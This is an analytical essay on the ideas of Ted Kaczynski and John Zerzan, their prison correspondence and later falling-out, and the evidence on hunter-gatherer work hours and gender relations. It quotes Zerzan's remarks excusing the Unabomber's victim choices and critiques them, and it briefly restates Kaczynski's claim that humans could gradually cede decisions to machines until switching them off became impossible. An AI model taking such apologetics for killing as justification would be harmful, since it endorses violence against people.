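# Kaczynski versus Zerzan: the split between anti-technology revolutionaries and anarcho-primitivists

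## What did Kaczynski and Zerzan each believe before they were in contact?

The American writers Ted Kaczynski (1942–2023) and John Zerzan (born 1943) separately concluded that modern technology makes people unfree and that reform cannot fix this. Between 1978 and 1995, Kaczynski murdered three people and injured 23 others with bombs. Zerzan is the best-known theorist of anarcho-primitivism, the anarchist view that civilization itself, from farming onwards, is the source of domination, and that hunter-gatherer life shows what freedom looks like. Anarcho-primitivism is a branch of green anarchism, whose members oppose the domination of nature as well as of people. The two men began corresponding after Kaczynski's arrest in 1996 and later fell out, but many of their disagreements were already present in what they had written before they met.

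*What We're Still Getting Wrong About the Unabomber* (Lossin, 2022) describes Kaczynski as a Harvard-educated mathematician living off the grid in Lincoln, Montana. In 1995, under the pen name "FC", he sent a 35,000-word manifesto to *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post*. According to the philosopher Ole Martin Moen's *The Unabomber's Ethics*, Kaczynski threatened to intensify the killings unless the papers printed it, and the FBI advised them to do so in the hope that a reader would recognize the author. The *Post* published it that September. Kaczynski's brother and sister-in-law recognized the style, and the FBI arrested him in April 1996. He took a plea bargain in 1998 and spent the rest of his life in prison.

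Zerzan grew up in Oregon, studied at Stanford and San Francisco State, and helped run a union of San Francisco social workers in the late 1960s. He turned against civilization itself in the early 1980s. Others helped develop this position. Watson (2010), in *Introduction to the Origins of Primitivism Set*, lists primitivist essays from the Detroit anarchist paper *Fifth Estate* going back to 1977, and a 1978 dispute between its staff and John and Paula Zerzan. Zerzan's main books before the manifesto were *Elements of Refusal* (1988) and *Future Primitive* (1994).

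### The manifesto's argument

Kaczynski's argument in *Industrial Society and Its Future* begins with the psychological claim that human beings have a need, probably biological, for what he calls the "power process". To satisfy it, a person must have a goal, make a real effort towards it, and succeed at least some of the time. Most people must also direct the effort themselves, alone or in a small group. Half a dozen people can satisfy the need by choosing an aim together and carrying it out, but not by working under rigid orders from above. Power alone is not enough either. Kaczynski argues that leisured aristocracies grow bored and demoralized because everything comes to them without effort.

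Kaczynski argues that when survival takes no effort, people invent goals, and he calls the pursuit of such a goal a "surrogate activity". His test is whether someone who had to spend most of his time getting food and shelter, through work that used his body and mind in varied ways, would still feel seriously deprived without the goal. If not, the pursuit is a surrogate activity. Kaczynski is confident that the Japanese emperor Hirohito, who studied marine biology, would not have missed it if he had had to feed himself. By this test, science, sport and art are largely surrogate activities, but love is not.

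Kaczynski uses "technological system" to mean modern industrial technology and the organizations that run it, which he treats as a single whole whose parts nobody can keep or drop separately. To explain how this system frustrates the power process, he sorts human drives by the effort needed to satisfy them. He argues that only drives people can satisfy with serious effort do any psychological good, and that industrial society makes some needs trivial and puts others out of reach. Food and shelter become trivial because an ordinary job mainly demands obedience. Security moves out of reach because it now depends on strangers who run nuclear plants or decide how much pesticide gets into food. A hunter facing hunger or a dangerous animal may die, but he can do something about the threat. Kaczynski therefore grants that primitive people were physically less safe but claims that they felt more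 secure. He defines freedom as control, held individually or in a small group, over the life-and-death matters of one's own existence, and he considers constitutional rights far less important.

The evidence for all this is thin. Kaczynski considers rival explanations of modern unhappiness, such as crowding, rapid change and the loss of community, and finds them insufficient, in large part because Americans on the nineteenth-century frontier lived with rapid change and few neighbors and seem not to have suffered for it. But his evidence for how the settlers felt is little more than the "optimistic and self-confident tone" of the period. (He is fairly candid about this sort of thing. His closing note calls the article no more than "a crude approximation to the truth".)

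Kaczynski argues that reforming the system cannot protect freedom, and his general argument rests on some rules of thumb about history. A small change to a long-term trend soon fades, while a change big enough to last alters the whole society in ways nobody can predict or design. Reforms that protect freedom will therefore be either too weak to last or too disruptive for reformers to accept. He remarks that the rule about small changes is "almost a tautology", since a trend that small changes could divert would not be a long-term trend. But a rule that is true by definition cannot show that the loss of freedom is such a trend, so his case depends on his more specific arguments.

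Kaczynski argues that when a decision affects a million people, each has on average a one-millionth share in making it, and that voting does not help. He also argues that nobody can keep advanced medicine without the chemistry, physics, computing and rich economy it needs. This shows that medicine depends on industry, but not that industry depends on every technique Kaczynski dislikes. A reformer who wants to ban hidden cameras, for example, needs only to show that industry could do without them.

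Kaczynski's best argument is about how choices disappear. When cars were new, nobody had to own one, and people who walked lost nothing. Then cities spread out around the car until most people could no longer walk to work, and traffic laws came to govern even people on foot. Each step looked like a gain to the people taking it. Kaczynski compares this to a chess player taking advice from a grandmaster. Each suggested move helps, but if the grandmaster suggests every move, the player is no longer playing his own game. The argument doesn't depend on a theory of history, and it explains why nobody stops the process, since nobody has a good reason to refuse any single step. He applies it to intelligent machines too. People could lose control without handing over power or having machines seize it. They would let machines make more and more of the decisions, because the machines made them better,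 until switching the machines off "would amount to suicide".

Kaczynski concludes from the failure of reform that revolution is necessary. Its main aim would be to overthrow the economic and technological basis of society, and overthrowing governments would be secondary. He leaves open whether it would involve violence and whether it would take days or decades. He even thinks revolution would be easier than reform, because people will make great sacrifices for a new world but very few for a permanent restraint on genetic engineering. The ideal he offers them is "wild nature", meaning whatever in the living world, including human nature, functions free of organized control. He doesn't propose a plan for the society that would follow.

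To go from "cannot be reformed" to "should be overthrown", Kaczynski also has to judge whether the harm is justified. He acknowledges that many people will die if the breakdown is sudden, because the world's population can no longer feed itself without advanced technology. He replies that a later collapse would be worse, which assumes that a collapse is coming anyway. He also replies that many people, himself included, value freedom and dignity above a long life. Even if they do, most of those who would die never made that choice.

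### Leftism, oversocialization and the word "anarchist"

Much of the manifesto concerns leftism, which Kaczynski treats as a psychological type and not only a set of policies. Leftists, in his sense, are drawn to equality, cooperation and the causes of victim groups, but believing that women or gay people should have equal rights does not by itself make someone a leftist. Kaczynski claims that leftists are defined by low self-esteem, guilt and a sense of powerlessness, which he calls "feelings of inferiority". He argues that these feelings lead them to identify with groups they privately regard as weak, and to look for power in a mass movement because they cannot imagine having any of their own.

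Kaczynski believed that an influential minority of leftists, many of them academics, also suffer from "oversocialization". They have absorbed society's moral code so thoroughly that even their rebellion appeals to it. They attack society for failing to live up to values it already professes, such as racial equality, nonviolence and kindness to animals, and he thought this protest helps the system run more smoothly. He saw modern leftism as partly a symptom of the frustrated power process, and concluded that a movement against technology must keep leftists out.

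Kaczynski's psychological account of leftists is hard to test because he admits that he cannot say clearly who is a leftist, and that some leftists may meet none of his criteria. He also attributes to leftists feelings that they "would never admit to themselves".

Kaczynski called himself an anarchist in 1995. He explained why in an April letter to *The New York Times*, quoted in Fleming's *Searching for Ecoterrorism* (2024), a study based on Kaczynski's papers. He wrote that he would ideally like to break society down into very small, completely autonomous units. In the manifesto, he likewise wrote that the anarchist wants individuals and small groups to control their own lives, and opposes technology because it makes small groups depend on large organizations. In a footnote, he limited this to "our particular brand of anarchism" and conceded that nonviolent anarchists would probably disown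 FC. By June he was telling the *Times* that he had needed some label and that only this one seemed to fit.

The anarchist label fitted Kaczynski loosely. Fleming finds no sign that he had read Proudhon, Bakunin, Kropotkin or Goldman, and observes that equality, which is central to anarchism, plays no part in his thinking, even a marginal one. In 2012 Kaczynski called his choice of the label "a big, big mistake".

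### Zerzan on domestication and symbolic culture

In *Future Primitive*, Zerzan credits the anthropologists Richard Lee and Marshall Sahlins with overturning the old picture of life before farming as brutal and deprived. Sahlins had popularized the claim of primitive affluence, that hunter-gatherers met their needs with few hours of work. Zerzan goes further, writing that life before agriculture was mostly leisured, healthy and close to nature, and that the sexes were equal.

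Zerzan offers several kinds of evidence for this equality. Gathered plants supplied most of the food, so women did not depend on men to eat. Women were as likely as men to have made the stone tools. Males lost their large canine teeth as humans evolved, which suggests to him that females preferred sociable mates who shared. He also holds that serious hunting came late.

Zerzan then asks why tools barely changed over more than two million years. The archaeologist Thomas Wynn had argued that making an Acheulian handaxe, a symmetrical stone tool used for about a million years, required the intelligence of a modern adult. Zerzan infers that early people were capable of art, number and farming but rejected them because they were content. He calls this "very plausible". But the same evidence would fit if farming had never occurred to them, and he gives no way to tell which explanation is right.

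What ended this life was a series of losses, and division of labor comes first in the series. It crept in so slowly that nobody noticed, and it began to break up a shared way of living. Symbolic culture followed. By this Zerzan means language, art, number and the measurement of time, all of which he holds to have separated people from direct experience. Ritual and art gave a group back some imitation of the unity it was losing. Shamans claimed as specialists a heightened perception that everyone had once shared. Language brought the flood of sensation under control, at the price of some openness to the world. Time, he suggests, may have been the earliest imposition of all. (*Elements of Refusal* had already put time, language, number, art and agriculture on trial in separate essays.)

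Domestication comes last in Zerzan's account. It is the taming of plants, animals and then people, and it began with agriculture. He thinks symbolic culture made domestication possible, because people who had learned to impose order on wild nature in ritual went on to do so in practice.

Zerzan's dates are hard to reconcile with his claim that division of labor led to symbolic art. The specialized plant collecting and hunting that he cites as early signs of divided labor go back about 15,000 years, while the "Venus" figurines he cites as early symbolic art go back 25,000. He can answer that division of labor was at work long before it left traces, and he does stress how gradual it was. But then he has no evidence for the first step of his account, which he himself offers only as "a reasonable hypothesis".

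### Separate roads, and an early disagreement

Kaczynski had not learned from Zerzan, despite the resemblance between them. Sean Fleming's 2021 article "The Unabomber and the Origins of Anti-Tech Radicalism" drew on the Kaczynski papers at the University of Michigan, including footnotes that Kaczynski left out of the published manifesto. Fleming traced the manifesto's main ideas to three writers. Kaczynski took his understanding of technology and part of his critique of leftism from the French sociologist Jacques Ellul. His idea of surrogate activities echoes what the British zoologist Desmond Morris called "survival-substitute activities". His idea of the power process combines Morris's "stimulus struggle" with the American psychologist Martin Seligman's work on learned helplessness, the condition of animals or people who stop trying after repeatedly failing to control what happens to them.

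Fleming also found that Kaczynski had not read Zerzan when he submitted the manifesto. In the later study, Fleming adds that Kaczynski had not even heard of Zerzan until after the arrest, and that the idea of oversocialization appears to come from the biologist René Dubos. Fleming's claim about Zerzan relies partly on Kaczynski's own word, in a letter from 2001, but the rest of the archive is consistent with it. The archive includes copies of much that the FBI took from the cabin, and the only recognizable anarchist who figures prominently in it is Ellul, whose books on anarchism Kaczynski had not read by then.

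Kaczynski and Zerzan had independently concluded that technology was not neutral and that people had lived better before it. Fleming sees a rough equivalence between oversocialization and domestication, since both terms describe an authentic human nature that society has suppressed. These similarities help explain why some green anarchists at first took Kaczynski for one of their own. In a passage that UnHerd quotes, Fleming says Kaczynski appeals to different kinds of radicals because he is hard to classify.

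But they opposed different things. Kaczynski wanted to be rid of technology that depends on large-scale organization, such as the refrigerator, which needs factory-made parts and electric power. He had no objection to technology that a village can make and mend for itself, such as water wheels and a blacksmith's steel. He expected people to live as peasants, herdsmen, fishermen or hunters after the system fell. Zerzan objected to farming and herding too, because he opposed domestication. Kaczynski's frontier settler satisfies the power process by turning wild land into a farm, which on Zerzan's account is domestication. Kaczynski did allow that most civilized societies had probably interfered with the power process to some degree, so their diagnoses differed partly in emphasis. But the manifesto contains nothing like Zerzan's case against language, number and art. Industry was also only one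 of the things Zerzan opposed. In *Green Anarchy, Primitivism, and the Critique of Technology*, a lecture given a decade later, Zerzan (2005) defined civilization by domestication and division of labor as well as industrial technology.

They also admired hunter-gatherers for nearly opposite reasons. Zerzan admired them because they had leisure, Kaczynski because they had to work at something that mattered. Kaczynski writes that people in primitive societies get the physical necessities "only at the cost of serious effort", and on his theory that effort is what makes the life satisfying. If hunter-gatherers fed themselves in a few easy hours, they should have been as bored as the aristocrats he describes. He does say that many primitive peoples are content to sit for hours doing nothing, which is hard to reconcile with this theory. Still, years before he wrote against the primitivists, his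 theory gave him a reason to want primitive life to be hard.

Kaczynski did not think primitive life was gentle, either. His manifesto mentions the abuse of women among Australian Aborigines, and in a 1985 letter to his brother, which Fleming quotes, he speculated that man, as a hunter, might have "some kind of a 'killer instinct'". Zerzan rejected that view of human origins. *Future Primitive* names Desmond Morris among the writers who had spread a bloodthirsty, macho version of prehistory.

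## How did the two men come into contact, and how did they break?

The press asked Zerzan about the bomber's ideas before Kaczynski had been identified. In April 1995 Kaczynski murdered Gilbert Murray, a timber-industry lobbyist in Sacramento, with a bomb. Taylor reported in *Real Anarchists Decry Unabomber* (1995) that a letter from "FC" demanding publication of the manifesto reached *The New York Times* the day the bomb arrived. The *Times* published excerpts from the letter at the end of the month, then sent a reporter, Kenneth Noble, to Eugene, Oregon, to ask Zerzan about the ideas in them. Noble's interview appeared in early May under the headline "Prominent Anarchist Finds Unsought Ally in Serial Bomber".

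A newspaper first linked the two men because of a resemblance. In *Running On Emptiness*, Zerzan (2002) recalls that the article "ended the obscurity in which I'd operated". It may also have brought him under suspicion. After several letters addressed to him never arrived that summer and a burglar took only his address book and a pair of old sneakers, he concluded that he was a suspect.

### What Zerzan said about the murders

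In the *Times* interview, Zerzan called it "kind of unfortunate" that such ideas needed "spectacular violence" to get into print. He added, "That's not the best way to do it." Sherman quotes the interview in *Anarchy in the USA*, a profile for *The Believer*. Later in May, Zerzan told Taylor that he took no responsibility for the bomber's actions, but he endorsed the ideas and was struck that they were getting out.

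Zerzan went further in "Whose Unabomber?", an essay from the same year quoted in an Anarchist Library chronology of Kaczynski's dealings with anarchists. He called the people building the high-tech future "little Eichmanns", after the Nazi official who organized the deportation of Jews to the death camps, and complained that only the bomber's targets had ever been called to account. He asked whether it was unethical to try to stop people whose work was bringing "an unprecedented assault on life". The people he had in mind included David Gelernter, a Yale computer scientist whom Kaczynski had injured.

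In making the comparison with Eichmann, Zerzan assumed what he needed to prove, that someone may be killed for designing software. Other anarchists rejected such reasoning at the time. The Berkeley paper *Slingshot* pointed out that a secretary might open the package. Wayne Price, in an article reprinted by The Anarchist Library, noted that the injured included students, a secretary and airplane passengers, and called the bomber "a murderer dragging noble ideas through the mud".

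Zerzan did not become more critical once he knew who the bomber was. In January 1998 he told an audience of more than 500 at the University of Oregon that there might be a parallel between Kaczynski and John Brown, who attacked a federal arsenal in 1859 to try to end slavery. People had thought Brown deranged too, and he later became a hero to abolitionists. Zerzan hoped that Kaczynski might one day also be seen "in a more positive light". In the memoir where he describes this speech, he introduces Murray as "head of public relations for the clear-cutting of the remaining forests".

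Years later the writer Ishkah, in *A Conversation with John Zerzan on Direct Action, School Shootings, Authenticity, Veganism*, objected that Brown had joined a conflict that already had two sides, whereas Kaczynski's bombs set off no wider revolt and did not frighten anyone out of their work. Zerzan replied that the public sympathy for Kaczynski in the 1990s had pleasantly surprised him. That may be true, but it doesn't answer the objection. He also thought that Kaczynski's targets had become "relatively more appropriate as he went along, as they became more lethal". He seems to have meant that the later victims had more to do with the technology Kaczynski opposed than the passengers on an airliner did. (Zerzan says that Kaczynski apologized for the airliner bomb.)

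In an interview for the podcast *Burn Wild*, transcribed by The Anarchist Library, Zerzan said he was not recommending mail bombs, but asked of the victims, "were those people innocent? I don't think so." Sherman calls him a lifelong pacifist, which is hard to reconcile with these remarks. Zerzan told Ishkah that breaking a window is not violence because an act is violent only if it is directed at some form of life, a definition that plainly covers Kaczynski's bombings.

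### Letters and jail visits

After Kaczynski was arrested in April 1996, Zerzan wrote to him, and the two were soon corresponding. A year later Zerzan took an overnight train south for their first meeting, at the Sacramento County Jail. They had met four times by the time Kaczynski was sentenced in May 1998.

Some accounts get the place or the date wrong. The proceedings were in Sacramento, as both Zerzan and Smithsonian Magazine's *When the Unabomber Was Arrested* record, and the *Times* interview came out almost a year before the arrest. An encyclopedia article, *John Zerzan*, instead says that he went to Colorado for the trial and met Kaczynski between proceedings, and it places the interview after that. The most likely reason for the confusion about the place is that Kaczynski later served his sentence in Florence, Colorado. The University of Oregon Libraries' *John Zerzan papers*, a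 guide to the collection, dates the first jail visit to 1995, which is impossible because Kaczynski had not yet been arrested.

Zerzan described the visits warmly. He found Kaczynski "very sharp and unassuming, with a sense of humor", if a little formal, and thought their similar backgrounds helped. Both came from Slavic families, had done well at school and then rejected academic life. Each had a younger brother who was a social worker.

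Kaczynski's lawyers sat in on all of Zerzan's visits and handled Kaczynski's mail. Three members of the legal team came to the first meeting, and on the way they asked Zerzan to talk Kaczynski into an insanity defense. He ignored the request. In August 1997, Zerzan asked Kaczynski to approve a public campaign built around the ideas in the manifesto. Kaczynski liked the plan but told him to persuade the lawyers, who had already made clear that they opposed it.

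Zerzan became something of a go-between as the trial approached. Kaczynski asked him to arrange a visit from Christine Craft, a Sacramento journalist, but the lawyers blocked it. He also asked for help in reaching Tony Serra, a radical San Francisco lawyer he wanted to take over the defense. In January 1998 the judge ruled that it was too late to change lawyers, and Kaczynski took the plea bargain. Zerzan writes of "a heavy emotional identification" with Kaczynski in these months, and of not knowing what his own part was supposed to be. Kaczynski might send an intense letter and then not write for weeks.

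Kaczynski valued the friendship too. *Burn Wild* found a letter in which he called Zerzan his "most loyal friend". Their ideas also seemed closer than they had been on paper in 1995. The Anarchist Library quotes Kaczynski writing after his arrest that the social ideal he would put forward was "the nomadic hunting-and-gathering society", which a primitivist could easily take for agreement.

Kaczynski had a practical reason to stress what he shared with Zerzan. The unsigned introduction to Jensen and Kaczynski's *Derrick Jensen Letters* describes his effort to recruit green anarchists and primitivists, which lasted from his capture until about the early 2000s. He sent articles to their magazines and wrote to several of their best-known figures, including Zerzan. According to the introduction, the letters started off friendly each time but deteriorated as Kaczynski accused the other person of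 being too leftist. His letters to the environmental writer Derrick Jensen had begun to take this turn by September 1998, but the change took longer with Zerzan.

### The letters of 2003 and 2004

Most of what is publicly known about the quarrel comes from *The Truth About Primitive Life* (Kaczynski, 2008), his essay against the primitivists. He dates their letters in the footnotes and quotes a few of Zerzan's phrases.

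Kaczynski wrote to Zerzan on 13 February 2003 to ask what evidence he had that hunter-gatherer men and women were equal. Zerzan replied on 2 March with a photocopied page from a book by the anthropologist Nancy Bonvillain. He conceded that the material was "obviously not definitive", but maintained that it was "completely representative in general". Kaczynski asked again on 16 March, and Zerzan wrote back twice before the end of the month.

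On 2 May Kaczynski pressed Zerzan for more. This time Zerzan sent his own essay "Future Primitive", which identifies most of its sources only by surname and year. He did not send the table with the full references, which is elsewhere in the book. Without it, and with no direct access to a library, Kaczynski could not look up those sources. He pointed this out in April 2004 and still did not get the table. His complaint was fair, but it shows that Zerzan was careless or tired of the subject, not that the sources were bad.

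In the same letter, dated 18 April 2004, Kaczynski questioned Zerzan's honesty. He wrote that Zerzan had "systematically excluded nearly all of the evidence that undercuts the idealized picture". Zerzan answered ten days later that he had not found many credible sources that contradicted his outlook. Kaczynski thought this hard to believe, because some of the counterexamples he had sent came from books that Zerzan himself had relied on. That is his strongest point in the exchange. A writer may have good reasons to discount part of a book he cites, but he ought to give them, and by Kaczynski's account Zerzan never did. (In the essay Kaczynski softened the charge a little, allowing that Zerzan might have deceived himself before he deceived anyone else.)

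Kaczynski asked on 11 May for permission to publish Zerzan's letters, and Zerzan refused on 20 May. Two days later Zerzan wrote again, objecting that Kaczynski's sources were "out of date". Kaczynski replied in the essay that they had to be old. By his reckoning, no unspoiled hunter-gatherer societies had existed for at least thirty years, so only older eyewitness reports could show how such people had lived. This is a good answer if Zerzan was complaining only about the age of the books, but a weaker one if he meant that later anthropologists had found mistakes in them. Kaczynski says that Zerzan did not explain the objection.

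Kaczynski called the replies "vague and evasive" and wrote that he would gladly have printed them so readers could judge for themselves. Zerzan's refusal is part of the reason his side is missing, but it is weak evidence that he had something to hide. Few people would let a man who had just called them dishonest use their private letters against them in print.

Kaczynski's account is also selective. He cites six of Zerzan's letters on gender equality but quotes only fragments of them. He says the remark about outdated sources was the only thing in them he "considered worth answering at this point". Zerzan may have made other arguments that Kaczynski dismissed but a reader might find worthwhile.

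Even so, Kaczynski thanks Zerzan at the end of the essay, along with others who sent him books, articles or other information, and says he could not have written it without that material.

### When it ended, and why

Kaczynski must have finished the essay after 22 May 2004, the date of the latest letter he cites. In one footnote he treats "at least thirty years" ago as meaning before 1975, so he probably wrote that note in 2004 or 2005. The copy that circulates online is dated 2008. It is about forty pages long but directs readers to "p. 167" for the list of works cited, so it evidently came from a longer book, and 2008 is probably that book's date. Some people date the essay to 2006. The compiler at The Anarchist Library puts Kaczynski's public break with anarchism in that year, which would fit an essay that circulated before the book came out but doesn't prove the date.

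The end of the friendship is harder to date, but it came some time after the accusation of April 2004. The introduction to the Jensen and Kaczynski letters says Kaczynski had split almost entirely from the anarchist movement by the late 1990s and early 2000s, which may be right about the movement but is too early for Zerzan. Zerzan's 2002 memoir refers to "Ted" throughout and mentions no quarrel. In 2003 Kaczynski was still writing to the publisher of the primitivist magazine *Species Traitor*, whom he calls a friend in the essay even while making an example of him. By 2014 Zerzan was telling an interviewer that he and Kaczynski were "not on terms anymore", according to *John Zerzan*.

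The two men also explained the break differently. Zerzan told the *Burn Wild* reporters that they parted ways because for Kaczynski "it must be only about technology". He made the same complaint to Ishkah, calling Kaczynski's focus "rigidly anti-tech" and his lack of interest in anything else "almost silly". Kaczynski's essay instead questions the primitivists' truthfulness. He accuses them of building a myth and ignoring whatever contradicts it, and concludes that nobody can make a revolution with "soft-headed dreamers, lazies, and charlatans". Archivists at the University of Oregon Libraries mention only "ideological differences".

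Both explanations could be true, but Zerzan's doesn't explain why the friendship lasted until 2004 and then ended. Kaczynski had already made technology his target in the manifesto, and Zerzan befriended him anyway. Their disagreement over this can explain why the friendship was fragile, but the charge of dishonesty was new in 2004, and Zerzan did not mention it to either interviewer.

Neither man gave violence as the reason for the break. Zerzan went on defending Kaczynski's choice of victims long after they had stopped speaking. Paul Rogers, an editor of the British magazine *Green Anarchist*, also wrote to Kaczynski in prison and fell out with him. He told the same podcast that the main issue was leftism, along with Kaczynski's undeveloped sexual politics. One of the reporters was struck that both friendships had ended over ideas rather than over the deaths of three people.

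The unpublished letters might change this account by showing who stopped writing, what the two men discussed between the sentencing in 1998 and the first question about gender in 2003, and whether Zerzan ever objected to the murders in private. Zerzan donated his correspondence with Kaczynski to the University of Oregon. The library kept it sealed until the week the *Burn Wild* reporters arrived, and they had about three hours to go through nine boxes. The collection is now open to the public. Kaczynski's own papers at the University of Michigan are the natural place to look for the replies that Kaczynski called evasive.

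## Does Kaczynski's case against the primitivist picture of hunter-gatherers hold up?

The quarrel in those letters was about facts that other people have studied. In the essay that came out of it, Kaczynski sets out to debunk the belief that before civilization people hardly worked, men and women were equal, and nobody fought, competed or ruled. He admits this is a caricature of what most primitivists think. He also says he will leave out most of the good things about primitive life because his purpose is to attack the myth. This approach works well against sweeping claims, which a few counterexamples can disprove, but it can't show what was typical.

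### Hours of work

In 2002 the magazine *Green Anarchy* said that hunter-gatherers usually worked no more than three hours a day. Kaczynski traces figures like this mainly to two essays, by the anarchist Bob Black and by Sahlins, who wrote that the Dobe Ju/'hoansi of southern Africa worked about 15 hours a week. Sahlins relied on fieldwork by Richard Lee, but Kaczynski had to rely on a 1989 summary by the anthropologist Elizabeth Cashdan, who reports that the people Lee studied worked more than 40 hours a week.

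Both numbers come from Lee. The 15 hours cover only hunting and foraging, while the 40 include other necessary work, largely preparing food and fetching firewood. Black explained this in his own essay, but Kaczynski says many primitivists found it convenient to overlook that passage. Even 40 hours may be too low. According to Cashdan, Lee left out childcare and may have done his research in the season when the Ju/'hoansi worked least.

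Sahlins also reported that two groups of Aboriginal Australians spent about 26½ and 36 hours a week hunting, collecting plants, preparing food and repairing weapons. These figures leave out collecting firewood, caring for children and moving camp, and the first group had no children to feed. Kaczynski is right that none of this evidence shows a three-hour day once all the work is counted.

Kaczynski makes his own estimate for the Sirionó of lowland Bolivia, who lived mostly by hunting and gathering but planted a few crops. His data come from Allan Holmberg, an anthropologist who lived with them in the early 1940s. The men hunted every other day on average, leaving at daybreak and usually returning between four and six in the afternoon. Kaczynski counts this as at least 11 hours, multiplies by three and a half days, and gets 38 hours a week of hunting alone. Holmberg also estimated that the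 Sirionó spent about half their waking time hunting and foraging. Kaczynski converts that to 56 hours a week, assuming a 16-hour waking day, and puts the total with other work at far more than 60.

The arithmetic is fine, but it treats every hour a man spent away from camp as work. Holmberg also reported that the Sirionó disliked building houses and gathering firewood but saw hunting and collecting "more as diversions than as work". (Kaczynski quotes this himself.)

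More recent figures come from the Agta, hunter-gatherers in the northern Philippines who also do some farm work. In *Engagement in agricultural work is associated with reduced leisure time among Agta* (2019), Dyble, Thorley and colleagues recorded what people in ten camps were doing at four points each day. The 142 adults spent 29% of daylight working outside camp, 24% on chores, 12% on childcare and 35% at leisure. If daylight lasts twelve hours, an adult spent about three and a half hours a day getting food or earning it, much as primitivists claim. Including chores and childcare, an adult worked nearly eight hours a day.

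| People | What the count includes | Hours a week |
|---|---|---|
| Dobe Ju/'hoansi | Hunting and foraging | About 15 |
| Dobe Ju/'hoansi | All necessary work except childcare | Over 40 |
| Sirionó men | Hunting | At least 38 |
| Agta adults | Work outside camp | About 25 |
| Agta adults | The same, plus chores | About 45 |
| Agta adults | The same, plus chores and childcare | About 55 |

The narrow count is still easy to mistake for the full one. According to a press release on the Agta study, reprinted by Seed Daily, Agta who mainly foraged worked an estimated 20 hours a week and those who mainly farmed 30. These figures evidently leave out chores and childcare.

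The same study supports the primitivists' claim that farming made people busier. Dyble and colleagues found that adults had less leisure in camps that did more farming and other non-foraging work, with women accounting for most of the difference. For every ten-percentage-point rise in the non-foraging share of a camp's outside work, the share of daylight women spent at leisure fell by almost three percentage points. Earlier research had also found worse health and higher child mortality in the more settled and agricultural camps. But most of these Agta were working in other people's rice fields, and foraging was unusually productive because they could trade about half their meat and fish for rice with more than twice the calories. The researchers therefore warn against drawing conclusions about prehistory from their results.

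Hunter-gatherers' work was also strenuous. Kaczynski notes that Sirionó hunters typically covered about fifteen miles a day, and he invites primitivists to try digging their dinner out of a mountainside. *Why Control Activity?*, a review of the biology of physical activity, found that hunter-gatherers and farmers without modern technology did not differ statistically in the energy they spent on activity relative to body weight. Western populations spent significantly less. The comparison covers only a few peoples, but it doesn't suggest that foraging was easier than farming.

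### The dilemma about rich land

Primitivists can reply that farmers had driven recent hunter-gatherers onto poor land, and that life was easier when they had the good land to themselves. Kaczynski doubts it. He knew the wild plants of the eastern United States, one of the most fertile regions in the world, and thought that feeding a family there would still take 40 hours a week. Black walnuts are plentiful, for instance, but a day's supply can take most of a day to crack and pick clean. Native Americans saved time by pounding nuts whole and boiling them so that the shells sank, but this was still considerable work. His estimate is a guess, and his experience of living off the land was solitary, which made everything harder.

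He then supposes for the sake of argument that three hours of work a day was enough. People with that much food nearby would have no need to keep moving and would probably settle. They could then store wealth and develop social ranks, as the peoples of the Northwest Coast of North America did. So the conditions that made work light also made hierarchy more likely, and primitivists can't count on having both ease and equality.

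This is the cleverest argument in the essay, but it describes a tendency. The Northwest Coast shows only that abundance can lead to hierarchy. The Agta are a partial counterexample. They have a good deal of leisure, yet according to *Hunter–Gatherer children's close-proximity networks*, they move often, store no food and have no political ranks. But they work much longer than three hours a day, so they don't show that the primitivist ideal existed in full.

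Darren Allen, who admires much of Kaczynski's work, responds to him differently in *The Truth About The Truth About Primitive Life* (2023). He says he objects to hierarchy only when it is rigid and coercive. This defends his own position but not Zerzan's. He also reads Kaczynski as arguing that a primitive society would only become civilized again, and compares this to refusing a bath because you will get dirty. The comparison doesn't address Kaczynski's argument here, which is about whether ease and equality went together in the past.

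### Men and women

Kaczynski spends the most space on Zerzan's claim that the sexes were equal. He compares authors' general statements with the details in their own books. Bonvillain, whose book Zerzan had cited in his letters, wrote that Ju/'hoansi society affirmed the equality of women and men. But she also reported that most leaders were men and that men did about two-thirds of the talking in mixed discussions. Families married girls in their early teens to much older men, and one woman remembered running away repeatedly.

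Colin Turnbull, who lived with the Mbuti of central Africa in the 1950s, wrote that a Mbuti woman was in no way a man's social inferior. But he also recorded that people thought some wife-beating was good, and that young men told him they sometimes forced girls to have sex during courtship. Kaczynski also acknowledges that husbands were not supposed to hit their wives on the head or face, and that when one man beat his wife too often, others in the camp found a way to stop him.

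The harshest evidence concerns Aboriginal Australians, among whom women had almost no power to choose their husbands. A young wife who ran away could expect to be severely clubbed and, if she kept running away, speared in the thigh. The anthropologist A. P. Elkin wrote that women sometimes lived in terror of compulsory sex at certain ceremonies. Kaczynski adds that customs varied across the continent and cites another writer who found real harmony in most Aboriginal families.

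These details refute the claim that equality was universal, but they do not show that women were as badly off among hunter-gatherers as among farmers. Primitivists most need that comparison, and Kaczynski never makes it. Allen makes it after conceding that some hunter-gatherer men treated women horrendously. He objects that the sample is small and that women often informally approved decisions that men appeared to make. He then reasons that happy and equal societies were probably more common further back in time, but his premise, that less civilization always means more freedom, is the claim in dispute.

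The Agta again fall between Kaczynski's picture and the primitivists'. Dyble and colleagues found no significant difference in leisure between men (34% of daylight) and women (36%), and having young children made little difference for either. Kaczynski had suspected that Ju/'hoansi women of childbearing age had much less leisure than men. Agta couples are also as likely to live with the wife's relatives as with the husband's, and men do not take several wives. This is good evidence of a fairly equal society, but it doesn't cover beatings or forced marriages.

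The argument has also extended to women's hunting. According to Allen, Zerzan spoke approvingly on his radio show of a 2023 paper by Anderson and colleagues that disputes the idea that men hunted and women gathered. Allen says the paper doesn't disprove that idea, but he gives no reasons. Among the Agta, no activity was exclusive to one sex, but men spent 41% of daylight working outside camp and women 17%, while women spent four times as long as men on childcare. Even if women hunted everywhere, that would not settle whether the sexes were equal, since a woman can hunt and still have no say in whom she marries.

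Some of Zerzan's other statements are wrong. In *Future Primitive* he wrote that childbirth among hunter-gatherers was free of difficulty or pain. Kaczynski cites Elizabeth Marshall Thomas, who lived with a San group in the Kalahari and described women in labor biting their hands until they bled. Zerzan also wrote that the Mbuti never acted out violence in their plays, but two eyewitnesses reported that they did.

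### What contact with outsiders does to the evidence

Detailed accounts of hunter-gatherers nearly always come from outsiders who arrived after trade, missionaries or neighboring farmers had changed how they lived. Kaczynski takes this problem seriously. When missionaries gave steel axes to the Yir Yoront of Australia, men lost authority over their wives and a trading system spanning hundreds of miles broke down. The Ju/'hoansi had probably traded with farmers and herders for about two thousand years, and the Mbuti had lived alongside village farmers for centuries. Headland, in *Hunter-Gatherers and Their Neighbors*, argued that such contact was long-standing and normal for most hunter-gatherers.

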